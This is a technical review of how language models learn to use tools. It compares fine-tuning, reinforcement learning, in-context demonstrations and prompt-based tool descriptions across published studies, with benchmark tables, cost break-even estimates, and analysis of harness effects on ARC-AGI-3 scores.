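ToolRL beat imitation in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the eighth. However, imitation made the largest model worse than it had been before training. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that the models answered with a search tool, that model scored 69.6 before training, 30.4 after imitation and 72.0 after ToolRL. Much of ToolRL's lead there comes from this drop, and better fine-tuning might have avoided some of it. One of the imitation results may also contain a copying error, because in a variant with only 400 examples, the 3B and 7B models have identical scores in six of the seven Berkeley columns.

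*Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Yang, Long and Chang, 2026) reports a smaller gain from ToolRL. It raised a Qwen model's Berkeley score by about 9 points, from 47.7 to 57.0, compared with 16 points for the largest model in the original paper. Both papers found that ToolRL lowered the score on the hardest level of API-Bank, from 44 to 38 in the original and from 44 to 33 in the later one. Yang and colleagues raised the API-Bank score to 63 by training a planner and a tool-calling model together and rewarding the planner based on how well the tool-calling model carried out its plans.

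Reinforcement learning didn't consistently stop models from calling a tool when none fits. ToolRL raised the rate at which the 3B Qwen model correctly declined to call a tool from 56% to 85%, but lowered the 1.5B model's rate from 82% to 56%. Rewarding longer reasoning cut the smallest model's rate to 5% and its overall Berkeley score from 46.2 to 33.2.

Other researchers have tried different rewards, which *MATCH* (2026) sorts into groups. Tool-N1 gives credit only for a fully correct result, Tool-Zero changes how strict the partial credit is as training goes on, and OTC-PO penalises unnecessary calls. *ToolVision* tests each question with and without tools before training, then rewards tool use only on questions where tools help. This seems a more direct way to teach a model when to call a tool, though it requires extra attempts at every question.

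### Taking the demonstrations out of the prompt

Demonstrations can also supply the early successes that reinforcement learning needs. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, put three demonstrations of web search in every training prompt. The model makes eight attempts at each question and learns from them through GRPO. Partway through training, Ye and colleagues cut the demonstrations to two, and later to none.

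In the notation of the first section, both $\theta$ and $D$ change. At first, the model relies on the demonstrations in $D$ to reason, search, read the results and answer. By the end, it has to do this using its weights $\theta$ instead. This moves the skill from the prompt to the weights using only three demonstrations, which GPT-5.2 wrote. The training questions need correct answers but no recorded searches.

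Ye and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and tested on five other sets of questions. The table gives the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly, without training | 14.5 | 19.8 |
| Search-R1 (reinforcement learning) | 31.1 | 38.2 |
| ParallelSearch (reinforcement learning) | not given | 41.8 |
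| O²-Searcher (imitation, then reinforcement learning) | 37.3 | not given |
| In-Context Reinforcement Learning | 40.2 | 49.1 |

The new method has the highest average at both model sizes. The smaller model's lead over O²-Searcher suggests that imitation isn't needed as a first stage, although O²-Searcher did better on two of the five sets. The size of the gains is harder to interpret because the paper describes the search tool once as live Google results and once as a keyword-based retriever. A better search tool would raise the scores regardless of how the model learned to use it.

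Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to solve competition maths problems by writing Python. It scored 64.1% on the 2024 AIME contest and 51.7% on the 2025 one, while ReTool, which begins with imitation, scored 67.0% and 49.3%. Each contest has 30 problems, so each difference is less than one problem.

The schedule for removing the demonstrations matters. Ye and colleagues' 7B model scored 75.4 on TriviaQA when they reduced the demonstrations from three to two to none, but 20.8 when they included a stage with one demonstration. The untrained model scored 40.8 by answering directly. Ye and colleagues think the extra stage encouraged the model to stop searching too early. A drop this large from one extra stage suggests that the method is fragile, and repeated runs would show whether the schedule caused the drop.

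The reward could also teach the model to search even when it already knows the answer. It gives 80% of its weight to the right answer and 20% to format, and an attempt without a search loses 0.02. This version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so even a small penalty can have a large effect. If seven attempts earn the full reward and the eighth differs only in skipping the search, the eighth's advantage is about −2.6, the same as if it had searched but answered incorrectly.

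### Synthetic tools and environments

Each training step needs several attempts at every task, and a long task can involve hundreds of calls. Real services are often unsuitable. A hotel can't accept thousands of practice bookings, and public services can be as unreliable as some in ToolBench. Developers therefore build environments, which combine tools, the data those tools work on, and a way to check the result.

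*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives unusually detailed figures for its agent training.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | real |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | real |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | real |
| General tool use | 4,417 | synthetic |

The general tasks come from 1,827 environments built by another agent. Given a category such as travel planning, this agent collects data from the internet into a database and writes tools for querying it. It then writes a simple task, a solution and a program that checks solutions, and makes the task harder over several rounds. A solution can get data only through the tools, not directly from the database.

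In one example, a user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs at least 800 yuan, that day's restaurant meals must total under 350 yuan and the attraction ticket must be under 120 yuan. The limits are looser if the hotel is cheaper. The model has 15 tools for looking up cities, prices, ratings, transport and weather, and for submitting its plan. Finding a valid plan takes many tool calls, but a program can check a plan quickly.

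DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which removes impossible tasks and those with broken checkers. The remaining tasks are still hard. On a sample of 50, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12%, and the best closed model solved 62%.

Developers differ in how they produce the tools' responses. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to write complete Python apps, such as shops and messaging services, each with its own database. In *SynthTools* (2025), Castellani, Ye and colleagues use a language model to simulate the tools, which let them create 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a small model, describes combining real services, executable tools and simulated parts. Code returns consistent results, while a simulation is quicker to create but its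 responses might omit a booking that the model being trained made ten calls earlier.

Some evidence suggests that practice with invented tools carries over to real ones. Castellani and colleagues report that training Qwen3 models on recorded attempts at their synthetic tasks improved scores on several benchmarks, including some with real APIs. However, this tested the synthetic tools, not reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 45.9% on MCP-Universe and 38.0% on MCP-Mark, two benchmarks of MCP tools, while the best of the other open models tested scored 35.6% and 24.4%. DeepSeek notes that its reinforcement learning hadn't included these benchmarks' tools or environments. But the models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the synthetic tasks contributed.

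Newer models train on a much larger scale. Lambert reports that Kimi K3's developers created 51,219,741 sandboxes while training the open-weight model, which was released in July 2026. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment where an agent can act without affecting anything outside it. Some contained imitations of Gmail, Notion and Slack, where one attempt at a task could take thousands of tool calls.

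Kimi K3's developers also varied the harness, because a model that always trains in the same one can come to depend on it. Lambert reports results from NVIDIA's Polar project that show how much the harness can matter. Reinforcement learning in the Codex harness, which was unfamiliar to the model, raised its score on a set of software repair tasks from 3.8% to 26.4%. In a familiar harness, the same training on the same tasks raised the score only from 34.6% to 35.2%. So most of the larger gain probably came from learning to work in the Codex harness, not from getting better at repairing software.

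Gains can also be large for models that have already learned by imitation. Lambert gives these scores for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

| Benchmark | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | After merging specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| TauBench Telecom (customer service) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 92.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 |
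| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 |

The last column reflects a problem with training on everything at once. As developers add more kinds of task, each kind makes up a smaller share of every training batch, so the model gets less practice at it. NVIDIA instead trained a specialist model for each domain and then combined their skills in one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar process, in which each specialist learns first by imitation and then through GRPO. The final model makes its own attempts, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialists.

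### What developers don't publish

Lambert says that the Kimi K3 report has about seven pages on environments and sandboxes but only one sentence on its reinforcement learning algorithm, and that sentence refers readers to an earlier model's report. DeepSeek says that V3.2's post-training cost more than 10% as much as its pretraining, and that its reinforcement learning ran for "thousands of steps". It presents only one task in full from the 1,827 synthetic environments, so readers can't judge how similar the rest are to the benchmarks. Training may include close copies of a benchmark's tools even if it doesn't include the exact tools.

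Lambert finds very little high-quality public data for this kind of training. One exception is TMax, a project he contributed to, which has released its code, data, models and about 14,600 environments for command-line tasks. Repeating the work is still expensive. A standard training run takes two to three days on eight servers with high-end graphics processors, and the sandboxes alone cost about $3,150 for one run of a 9-billion-parameter model.

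## Which approach does better on the same tools, and at what cost?

A fair comparison would use the same model, tools and examples, and change only whether the information goes into the weights or the prompt. It would also test a fine-tuned model that gets tool descriptions in its prompt, since most developers now combine the two approaches. Few studies come close to this. Most train the fine-tuned model on thousands of examples but show the prompted model only a handful.

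*On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (2023), an early attempt at this comparison, tested open models on eight tasks, first with plain prompting and then with a combination of fine-tuning, retrieved demonstrations and stricter instructions. The combination made the best open models competitive with GPT-4 on half of the tasks. The main comparison kept the models and tools the same but added all three techniques at once, so we can't tell how much the fine-tuning contributed. The paper estimates that preparing the data takes about one developer day per tool.

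### Fifty tools, learned or looked up

In *LLMs in the Imaginarium*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested prompting and fine-tuning separately on 50 APIs from ToolBench, including search engines, a weather service and a number translator. To collect examples, they had ChatGPT invent a request for a tool, try calls until one worked and judge whether it had met the request. ChatGPT could see its recent attempts and a list of its earlier requests, which kept it from repeating requests. After 60 attempts per tool, the researchers set aside 15 examples for testing and paraphrased the rest into about 140 for training.

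The prompted models received documentation and the eight examples most similar to the user's request. The fine-tuned models trained on all of the roughly 7,000 examples and had no documentation during the test. The table gives the percentage of calls with the right tool and the right arguments.

| Model | Documentation only | Documentation and eight examples | Fine-tuned, no documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
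| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 10.7 | 41.7 | 73.3 |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 32.7 | 62.9 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 30.1 | 47.9 | 76.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.5 | 75.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 60.8 | 76.3 | not tested |

Fine-tuning did clearly better than prompting for the three open models, on tools that were all in the training data. Both approaches used examples from the same pool, but the fine-tuned models learned from far more of them. The prompted open models had the advantage of a shorter tool list. The full documentation didn't fit in Llama-2's context window, so the researchers gave them only the 15 tools most similar to the correct one, which are also the easiest to confuse with it.

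Part of the gap comes from formatting. Even with eight examples, 30% of Mistral's calls were malformed, compared with 1% after fine-tuning. GPT-4 rarely made malformed calls, and with eight examples it came within half a point of the fine-tuned Mistral, a difference of about four requests out of 750. The fine-tuned Mistral has a substantial lead only when GPT-4 has no examples, although Wang and colleagues say that it outperforms GPT-4.

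General tool training helped much less than training on these 50 tools. ToolLLaMA, also based on Llama-2, scored 37.3 with the documentation in its prompt, although its training data covered the same tools among thousands of others.

Neither method can make up for everything a small model doesn't know. Nearly half of the errors that Wang and colleagues examined in the fine-tuned Mistral came from missing common sense or world knowledge. In one case, a tool required the four-character code for a transit station, and the model invented one.

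### Training away a 2,200-token catalogue

Fine-tuning can also shorten the prompt, which was the main aim of Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*. They used AssetOpsBench, an industrial equipment benchmark with 23 tools on five MCP servers. One question is which of a chiller's possible failures its sensors can detect. To answer it, the model has to plan four calls: find the chiller's ID, list its sensors, look up its possible failures and match the failures to the sensors.

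The tool descriptions take up about 2,200 of the usual prompt's 2,400 tokens. To remove them, Shemla and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the full catalogue and write training examples, including facts about the tools and plans for answering requests. They then fine-tuned two small models on 1,741 examples without the catalogue in the prompt, using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the model's frozen weights at lower precision. This cut the prompt to about 128 tokens.

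The next table shows results on 30 new requests involving the same tools. The F1 score measures whether a plan includes the right tools and servers, and Gemini rated the plans from 1 to 5.

| Model | Tool descriptions in the prompt | F1 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, untrained | no | 0 | 1.88 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, untrained | yes | 0.47 | 2.88 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, fine-tuned | no | 0.635 | 3.60 |
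| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | no | 0.605 | 3.78 |

The fine-tuned Gemma beat the untrained one even though it wasn't given tool descriptions. But its training also included writing plans, while the untrained model was given no worked plans. Gemma's improvement may therefore have come mostly from training on the task, and another of the paper's experiments also suggests this. After training on about 1,200 plans alone, Gemma got a rating of 3.90. After training on about 500 facts about the tools, it got 2.59, worse than the untrained model with descriptions.

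Testing a fine-tuned model with the descriptions still in its prompt would help separate the two explanations, but Shemla and colleagues leave that to future work. An untrained model given a few sample plans would also have been a stronger baseline.

The test used only thirty requests, and repeated runs with the same settings got ratings from 3.60 to 3.88, but fine-tuning's lead over the untrained model is larger than that spread. Gemini might give higher ratings to plans that resemble the examples it helped to write, but fine-tuning also gets a higher F1 score, which doesn't depend on Gemini's judgement. The scores are for plans rather than completed tasks, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Shemla and colleagues ran only ten plans from start to finish, and seven succeeded.

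### One adapter for each tool

A single set of trained matrices, called an adapter, was enough for 23 tools. *ParaTool* gives each tool its own adapter, which allows it to cover about 2,000. For each action, a small network called a gate compares the request and the earlier calls with every candidate tool's documentation, and assigns each tool a weight $\alpha_i$. The weights add up to 1. If $\Delta\theta_i$ is the change that tool $i$'s adapter makes to the model, the combined change is

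$$\Delta\theta = \sum_i \alpha_i \, \Delta\theta_i$$

The model then generates its next action with the weights $\theta + \Delta\theta$. Training has three stages:

1. Each adapter trains separately on examples of its own tool, some with documentation in the prompt and some without.
2. The gate learns to predict which tool comes next.
3. The adapters train together, mixed in the proportions that the gate chooses.

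Mixing the adapters lets the model recover from some of the gate's mistakes. In one example, a user wanted details about Dallas/Fort Worth airport. The gate gave the airline details tool a weight of 0.278 and the airport details tool 0.263, but the model still called the airport tool. With only the highest-weighted adapter loaded, the model looked for an airline called "DFW" and found nothing.

*ParaTool* compares this method with prompting on StableToolBench and on the "live" part of the Berkeley leaderboard. The table shows average pass rates for StableToolBench and average accuracy for the Berkeley leaderboard.

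| Method | StableToolBench: Llama-3.1-8B | StableToolBench: Qwen2.5-7B | Berkeley live: Llama-3.1-8B | Berkeley live: Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation in the prompt | 56.1 | 58.1 | 61.0 | 65.4 |
| Documentation and examples in the prompt | 65.7 | 67.0 | 71.4 | 74.1 |
| One adapter for all tools | 35.2 | 39.3 | 49.7 | 45.8 |
| One adapter per tool | 69.6 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 77.3 |

Every row uses the same models and tools, and the prompts use examples from the collection the adapters were trained on. The researchers tested different numbers of examples per prompt, up to 40, to find what worked best. Prompting is therefore a stronger baseline here than in the QLoRA study, but separate adapters still beat it.

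For Qwen, the Berkeley averages overstate the lead of separate adapters over prompting with examples. The averages give three categories equal weight, although two of them together contain only 40 of the 1,093 questions. In the third category, which has the other 1,053, the lead is 4.1 points for Llama but only 1.1 for Qwen.

The single shared adapter did worse than documentation alone, although Shemla and colleagues had success with one. The number of tools probably matters, because one adapter has much less room for each tool's details when there are 2,000 tools than when there are 23. The tasks and training data also differ, so these two papers can't establish how many tools one adapter can handle.

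Even with separate adapters, the prompt lists the names of the available functions and their arguments, and only the descriptions and detailed schemas move into the weights. A model can infer a lot about a tool from these names, so the results don't show that the adapters store everything needed to use it.

Every tool in the tests also had its own trained adapter, and the method can't use a new tool until someone trains an adapter for it. On StableToolBench, this training took an average of 75 examples per tool.

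In return, the method used 92% less computation to answer a request on StableToolBench than prompting with both documentation and examples. The saving over documentation alone would be smaller, and neither comparison includes the computation used for training.

### The same examples in both places

None of these studies gives the prompted model as many examples as the fine-tuned one. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) does, but it uses artificial languages instead of tools. A set of rules generates each language's strings. One rule might allow part of a string to be either "3 1" or "1 2 3", and other rules determine how such parts can combine.

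The study tested 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, either fine-tuning each model on sample strings or putting the same strings in its prompt. It then checked whether the model gave new valid strings a higher probability than strings with one symbol added, removed or changed. A score of 0.5 means the model couldn't tell them apart, and 1 means it always could.

With the same examples, fine-tuning did better than prompting in most models, and its lead usually grew with the number of examples. Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, for instance 512. Prompting results varied widely, with average scores for model families ranging from 0.59 to 0.78 with up to 32 examples. When Ghosh and colleagues tested the models on languages with slightly different rules, the two methods did about equally well, and both worked only on the language closest to the original.

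Fine-tuning can therefore get more out of the same examples, but this result may not carry over to tools. The prompts in this experiment contained no instructions, so the models had to work out every rule from examples. A tool description can state the rule directly, and one line explaining that N counts days from today could replace dozens of sample calls. Pretraining also gives a model useful knowledge about a tool called `forecast_weather`, but none about an invented language. Ghosh and colleagues used models without instruction training and tested whether they recognised valid strings, not whether they could write correct calls.

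Prompting worked worst when the language used tokens that had rarely appeared in pretraining, while fine-tuning was less sensitive to the choice of tokens. Prompting might also work poorly for unusual tools, such as a company tool full of internal codes, but the study did not test this.

*Small Models, Big Tasks* (Kavathekar, Donakanti et al., 2025) helps with another missing comparison, between prompting and fine-tuning when the tool descriptions stay in the prompt. The study covered five models with 1.35 to 3.8 billion parameters and 5,000 test requests. The models did better with three examples in the prompt than with none, and best after fine-tuning on up to 55,000 examples, although the benefit varied between models. They often failed to follow the required output format. Training can therefore help small models even when they can read the tool descriptions, but the comparison is uneven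 because fine-tuning used tens of thousands of examples, compared with three in the prompt. The training and test requests also came from the same dataset, so the fine-tuned models had probably seen many of the tools before.

### Learning new tools and forgetting old ones

Fine-tuning a model on new tools can make it forget old ones, whereas adding a tool's description to the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Wang and colleagues measured this forgetting by dividing their 50 tools into four batches and training a version of Llama on one batch after another. In a second experiment, they mixed in 10% of the examples for each earlier tool, a technique called rehearsal. The table shows the model's accuracy on the first batch.

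| Latest batch in training | Without rehearsal | With rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| Second | 1.7 | 76.1 |
| Third | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| Fourth | 0.0 | 65.0 |

Without rehearsal, the model forgot the first batch of tools almost completely after one more round. Rehearsal prevented most of this loss. Across all 50 tools, the final model scored 72.8 with rehearsal and 34.7 without it, compared with 74.1 for a model trained on all the tools at once. Even with rehearsal, the score on the first batch fell by about 5 points each round. Four rounds are too few to show whether that decline would level off, which matters to a company that adds tools every month.

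Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to tools. Shemla and colleagues tested their models on 100 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and reasoning, and found that fine-tuning lowered Gemma's score from 84% to 67% and Qwen's from 75% to 46%. With a smaller adapter, Gemma's score still fell to 69%. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, scores on two general tests barely changed, perhaps because every round of training included 2,000 general examples. The two studies also used different models and training methods, which may have contributed to the different results.

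Developers can also limit the damage by keeping tool knowledge separate from the original weights, as ToolkenGPT does with its tool tokens. If the tool knowledge is in a separate adapter, the software can switch it off for requests that don't need tools. But the system then has to recognise those requests, and a conversation may need both tools and general knowledge. ParaTool gives each new tool its own adapter, but its last stage trains the adapters together, so adding a tool may mean repeating some of that training to keep the others working.

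### When does a shorter prompt pay for the training?

The prompt in the QLoRA study shrinks from 2,400 tokens to 128, which saves 2,272 tokens per request. At an assumed small-model price of $0.10 per million input tokens, that saves about $227 per million requests.

Training Gemma took 56 minutes on one graphics processor, which costs $3.67 at the study's rate of $3.93 an hour. Savings from the shorter prompt would cover that after about 16,000 requests. The $3.67 excludes the labor of preparing examples and checking the new model. If each tool update takes one developer day, as in the 2023 estimate of a day per tool, and a day costs $600, each update costs about $604. That total excludes the cost of creating the original training set.

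Prompt caching reduces the saving. The tool catalogue is the same in every request, so a provider can store the results of processing it and reuse them instead of starting again. Providers that offer this usually charge less for the reused tokens. If a fraction $h$ of requests can use the cache, and a cached token costs a fraction $c$ of the normal price, the number of requests per month needed to break even is

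$$N = \frac{m\,C}{S\,p\,(1 - h + hc)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tool updates per month, $C$ the cost of each update, $S$ the number of tokens saved per request, and $p$ the normal price of a token. The table assumes that 90% of requests use the cache and that cached tokens cost $p/10$ each.

| How often a tool changes | Requests per month to break even, no caching | Requests per month to break even, with caching |
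|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 220,000 | 1.2 million |
| Once a month | 2.7 million | 14 million |
| Once a week | 11.5 million | 61 million |

In this example, caching makes the break-even point about five times higher. If the token price rose tenfold and the other costs stayed the same, every figure in the table would fall to a tenth of its value. Larger models cost more per token, but they also cost more to train, and some providers don't let customers fine-tune them.

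The calculation assumes that both versions work equally well and that the fine-tuned model costs no more to run. A company may have to pay for a dedicated server to run the fine-tuned model, which could easily outweigh a saving of $227 per million requests. Even a small improvement in quality could matter more than either cost. If each failed request costs a company $1 in staff time, preventing one failure per 1,000 requests saves $0.001 per request, more than four times the saving in tokens.

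Caching makes long prompts cheaper, but the tool descriptions take up the same space in the context window. The space hardly matters when the descriptions total 2,200 tokens. With a catalogue of 50,000 tokens, tool search can free most of it without any training, as long as the search finds the right tools.

### When each approach makes sense

Training on particular tools looks most useful for a small model that handles many similar requests with a short, stable list of tools. AssetOpsBench is close to this case. The developer also needs enough examples of realistic requests, since training on plans helped much more than training on facts about the tools. A model that is also used for other tasks needs either general examples in its training data or a way to run without the adapter.

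Descriptions in the prompt are the better choice when tools change often or traffic is low, and they also suit models that already write well-formed calls. Adding relevant examples is worth trying before any fine-tuning. Eight retrieved examples raised GPT-4's score by 15.5 points in the 50-tool test, and a developer can update them as soon as a tool changes.

For small models, combining training with tool descriptions may work better than either alone. Gorilla did best when it was trained with documentation and then given the correct page, but it lost this advantage when the search for that page was poor.

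A model trained without tool descriptions may not follow a correction in its prompt. The version of Gorilla that had memorised its APIs did no better when given the correct documentation. If the weather service is likely to renumber its days, the training examples should include its description, with the numbering varied between examples, so that the model learns to check the description.

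## How much do tools change what a model can do?

Tools can help a model in three ways. They can supply information it lacks, such as tomorrow's weather forecast. They can do calculations it does badly, such as multiplying long numbers. And they can carry out actions that no model can perform by writing text alone, such as reserving a hotel room.

More training can replace some of this help. A larger model trained on more text recalls more facts and makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, so an encyclopedia or a calculator helps it less. But more training can't supply tomorrow's forecast or reserve a room. The benefit of tools is therefore hard to express as a single number.

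### Memorising facts or looking them up

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* that a model's size limits how many facts its weights can hold, but a model of fixed size can look up any number of facts with a tool. The paper's version for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 is titled *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.

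In this setting, a fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne", "birthplace" and "Germany". A model has stored a dataset if it gives the right value for every name and attribute. How many parameters does a model need to be able to store any possible dataset of a given size?

The proof works by counting. If a model has $P$ parameters and the computer stores each one in $b$ bits, the weights have at most $2^{bP}$ possible settings. One setting always gives the same answers, so two different datasets need two different settings. With $|N|$ names and $|V_a|$ possible values for attribute $a$, the number of possible datasets is $\left(\prod_a |V_a|\right)^{|N|}$. There must be at least as many settings as datasets, and taking logarithms gives

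$$P \ge \frac{|N|}{b} \sum_{a} \log_2 |V_a|$$

The number of parameters therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. Houliston and colleagues used invented biographies with 7 possible birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which comes to about 31 bits per person. They cite earlier findings that language models store about 2 bits per parameter in practice. At that rate, storing one biography takes about 16 parameters, and storing a million takes about 16 million.

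Looking facts up requires much less of the model. It recognises the attribute from the wording of the question, writes the matching database query, copies the name into it, and later copies the returned value into the answer. Copying works the same way for ten names or ten million. Houliston and colleagues show that a transformer (the usual design for language models) with at most eight layers can do all this, and that the number of parameters it needs grows at most with the square of the number of attributes. The same weights work with any database of this kind, including after its contents change.

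The proof assumes that questions follow fixed templates, that the text fits in the context window and that the database is always right. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The facts still take up space, but in the database instead of the model's weights.

Houliston and colleagues trained small models, with up to about 600,000 parameters, from scratch and found that they could learn to look facts up. The models that memorised facts needed roughly 8 more parameters for each additional fact to reach 95% recall. The models with a database also needed to be larger as the number of facts grew, but only up to about 1,000 facts, after which the required size levelled off. With fewer facts, the database models memorised their training examples, and on a new database they did worse than a model that gives the same answer to every question. They learned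 the general rule for writing a query when they had more facts to learn from.

A second experiment fine-tuned existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 50,000 facts. Memorising the facts lowered their scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The smaller models lost the most, but the larger ones also declined when they memorised more than 10,000 facts. Learning to query a database instead left the scores almost unchanged and took fewer than 20 training steps once the dataset was large enough. But it made training slightly unstable, and every answer required a query.

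The theorem's limit can't fully explain this damage. At 2 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model has room for about 2 billion of these facts, so 50,000 would fill less than 0.01% of that space. Either pretraining had already used most of the room, or the new training disturbed what the weights already held. Houliston and colleagues mention both causes. For a developer with a modest number of facts, this disturbance is a more immediate concern than the limit.

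The theorem compares memorising facts with looking them up, not fine-tuning with prompting. Both groups of models in the experiments learned by training. Those with a database had its query format in their weights, as Toolformer did with its five tools, so they are examples of tool-oriented learning. The result is a good reason to give a model a database, but it doesn't show whether the instructions for using it belong in the weights or the prompt.

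*T1* (2025), a paper on small models that use tools to check their work, proves a similar theorem about computation. In the paper's setting, a model without tools has to store a large amount of its training data to check nearly perfectly whether $a + b = c$, while a model with a tool that checks sums needs to store none of it.

### Converting a gain into training compute

These theorems don't say how much tools help on ordinary tasks. An early attempt to measure this came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed what they call post-training enhancements, a category that includes tools, better prompts and software that organises a model's work. Papers on these techniques report gains on different benchmarks, so the researchers converted the gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

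1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation $C$, and measure its score with the enhancement.
2. Estimate the computation $C'$ that it would take to train a model that gets the same score without the enhancement.
3. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

If a model with a calculator does as well as a model that has no calculator but took five times as much computation to train, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published results and ran no experiments. They mostly looked for cases where a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, which gives a minimum for the gain.

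| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of fine-tuning, as a share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, on facts, arithmetic and dates | more than 20 | about 0.1% |
| Toolformer, on trivia-style questions | more than 7 | about 0.1% |
| Toolformer, on questions in other languages | no significant gain | about 0.1% |
| WebGPT, on long answers | about 13 | about 0.01% |
| RETRO (retrieval of similar text), on predicting text | from almost none to 43 | less than 3.3% |

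The low compute requirements are easier to trust than the gains. Toolformer's estimated gain of 20 comes from outscoring GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computation to train. But on ASDiv, one of the arithmetic benchmarks, Toolformer slightly outscored GPT-3 even with its tool calls switched off. By this method, fine-tuning alone would have a gain of more than 20 on that benchmark.

On the date questions, GPT-3 did worse than GPT-J, the much smaller model that Toolformer started from. When a larger model does no better, a ratio of computation is a poor measure of how much the tool helps. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a high gain may only mean that extra training doesn't help on that benchmark. The figure for WebGPT compares the benefit of eight times as many browsing demonstrations with the benefit of a larger model, so it measures the effect of extra practice with the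 browser rather than the effect of the browser itself.

Davidson and colleagues list further weaknesses. Some comparisons are between models with different designs and training data, many models weren't trained with the best balance of size and data for the computation used, and papers may favour benchmarks on which their method does well. A gain of 20 in arithmetic is also less useful than 20 times the training, which would improve the model at many other tasks too.

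The method does not work for actions. Davidson and colleagues describe a system in which GPT-4 sends instructions to laboratory equipment that synthesises chemicals. No amount of extra training would let a model without tools do that, so there is no $C'$ to estimate.

There doesn't seem to be a newer measurement of this kind for tools alone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) refines the unit so that a gain can depend on a model's size, but applies it to pretraining methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal Anthropic estimate that all post-training enhancements together add a threefold efficiency improvement each year. Eli and Joel wrote *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* as a direct follow-up to the 2023 paper, but warn that it contains a lot of guesswork.

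### One model in two harnesses

Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another, since a bare model can't do most agent tasks. A recent comparison of this kind shows that performance can depend heavily on the harness, even when the model and available actions stay the same.

ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's results for Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra had to decide what to carry forward in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own context-management features. It kept the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation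 so that the model can continue from it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, while the cost of the run fell from $26,000 to about $19,000. With the adapter, Astra scored higher at no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

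OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and switching on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning kept, so some of the improvement may come from matching those training conditions, as with the harnesses in the section on reinforcement learning.

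The gap between Astra's two scores therefore measures the effect of context management and is weak evidence about the effect of tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it execute code, and Astra wrote its own maze solver and a program to predict patrols' movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

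Comparing models tested with different harnesses can badly distort the gap between them. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still eight times Sol's score.

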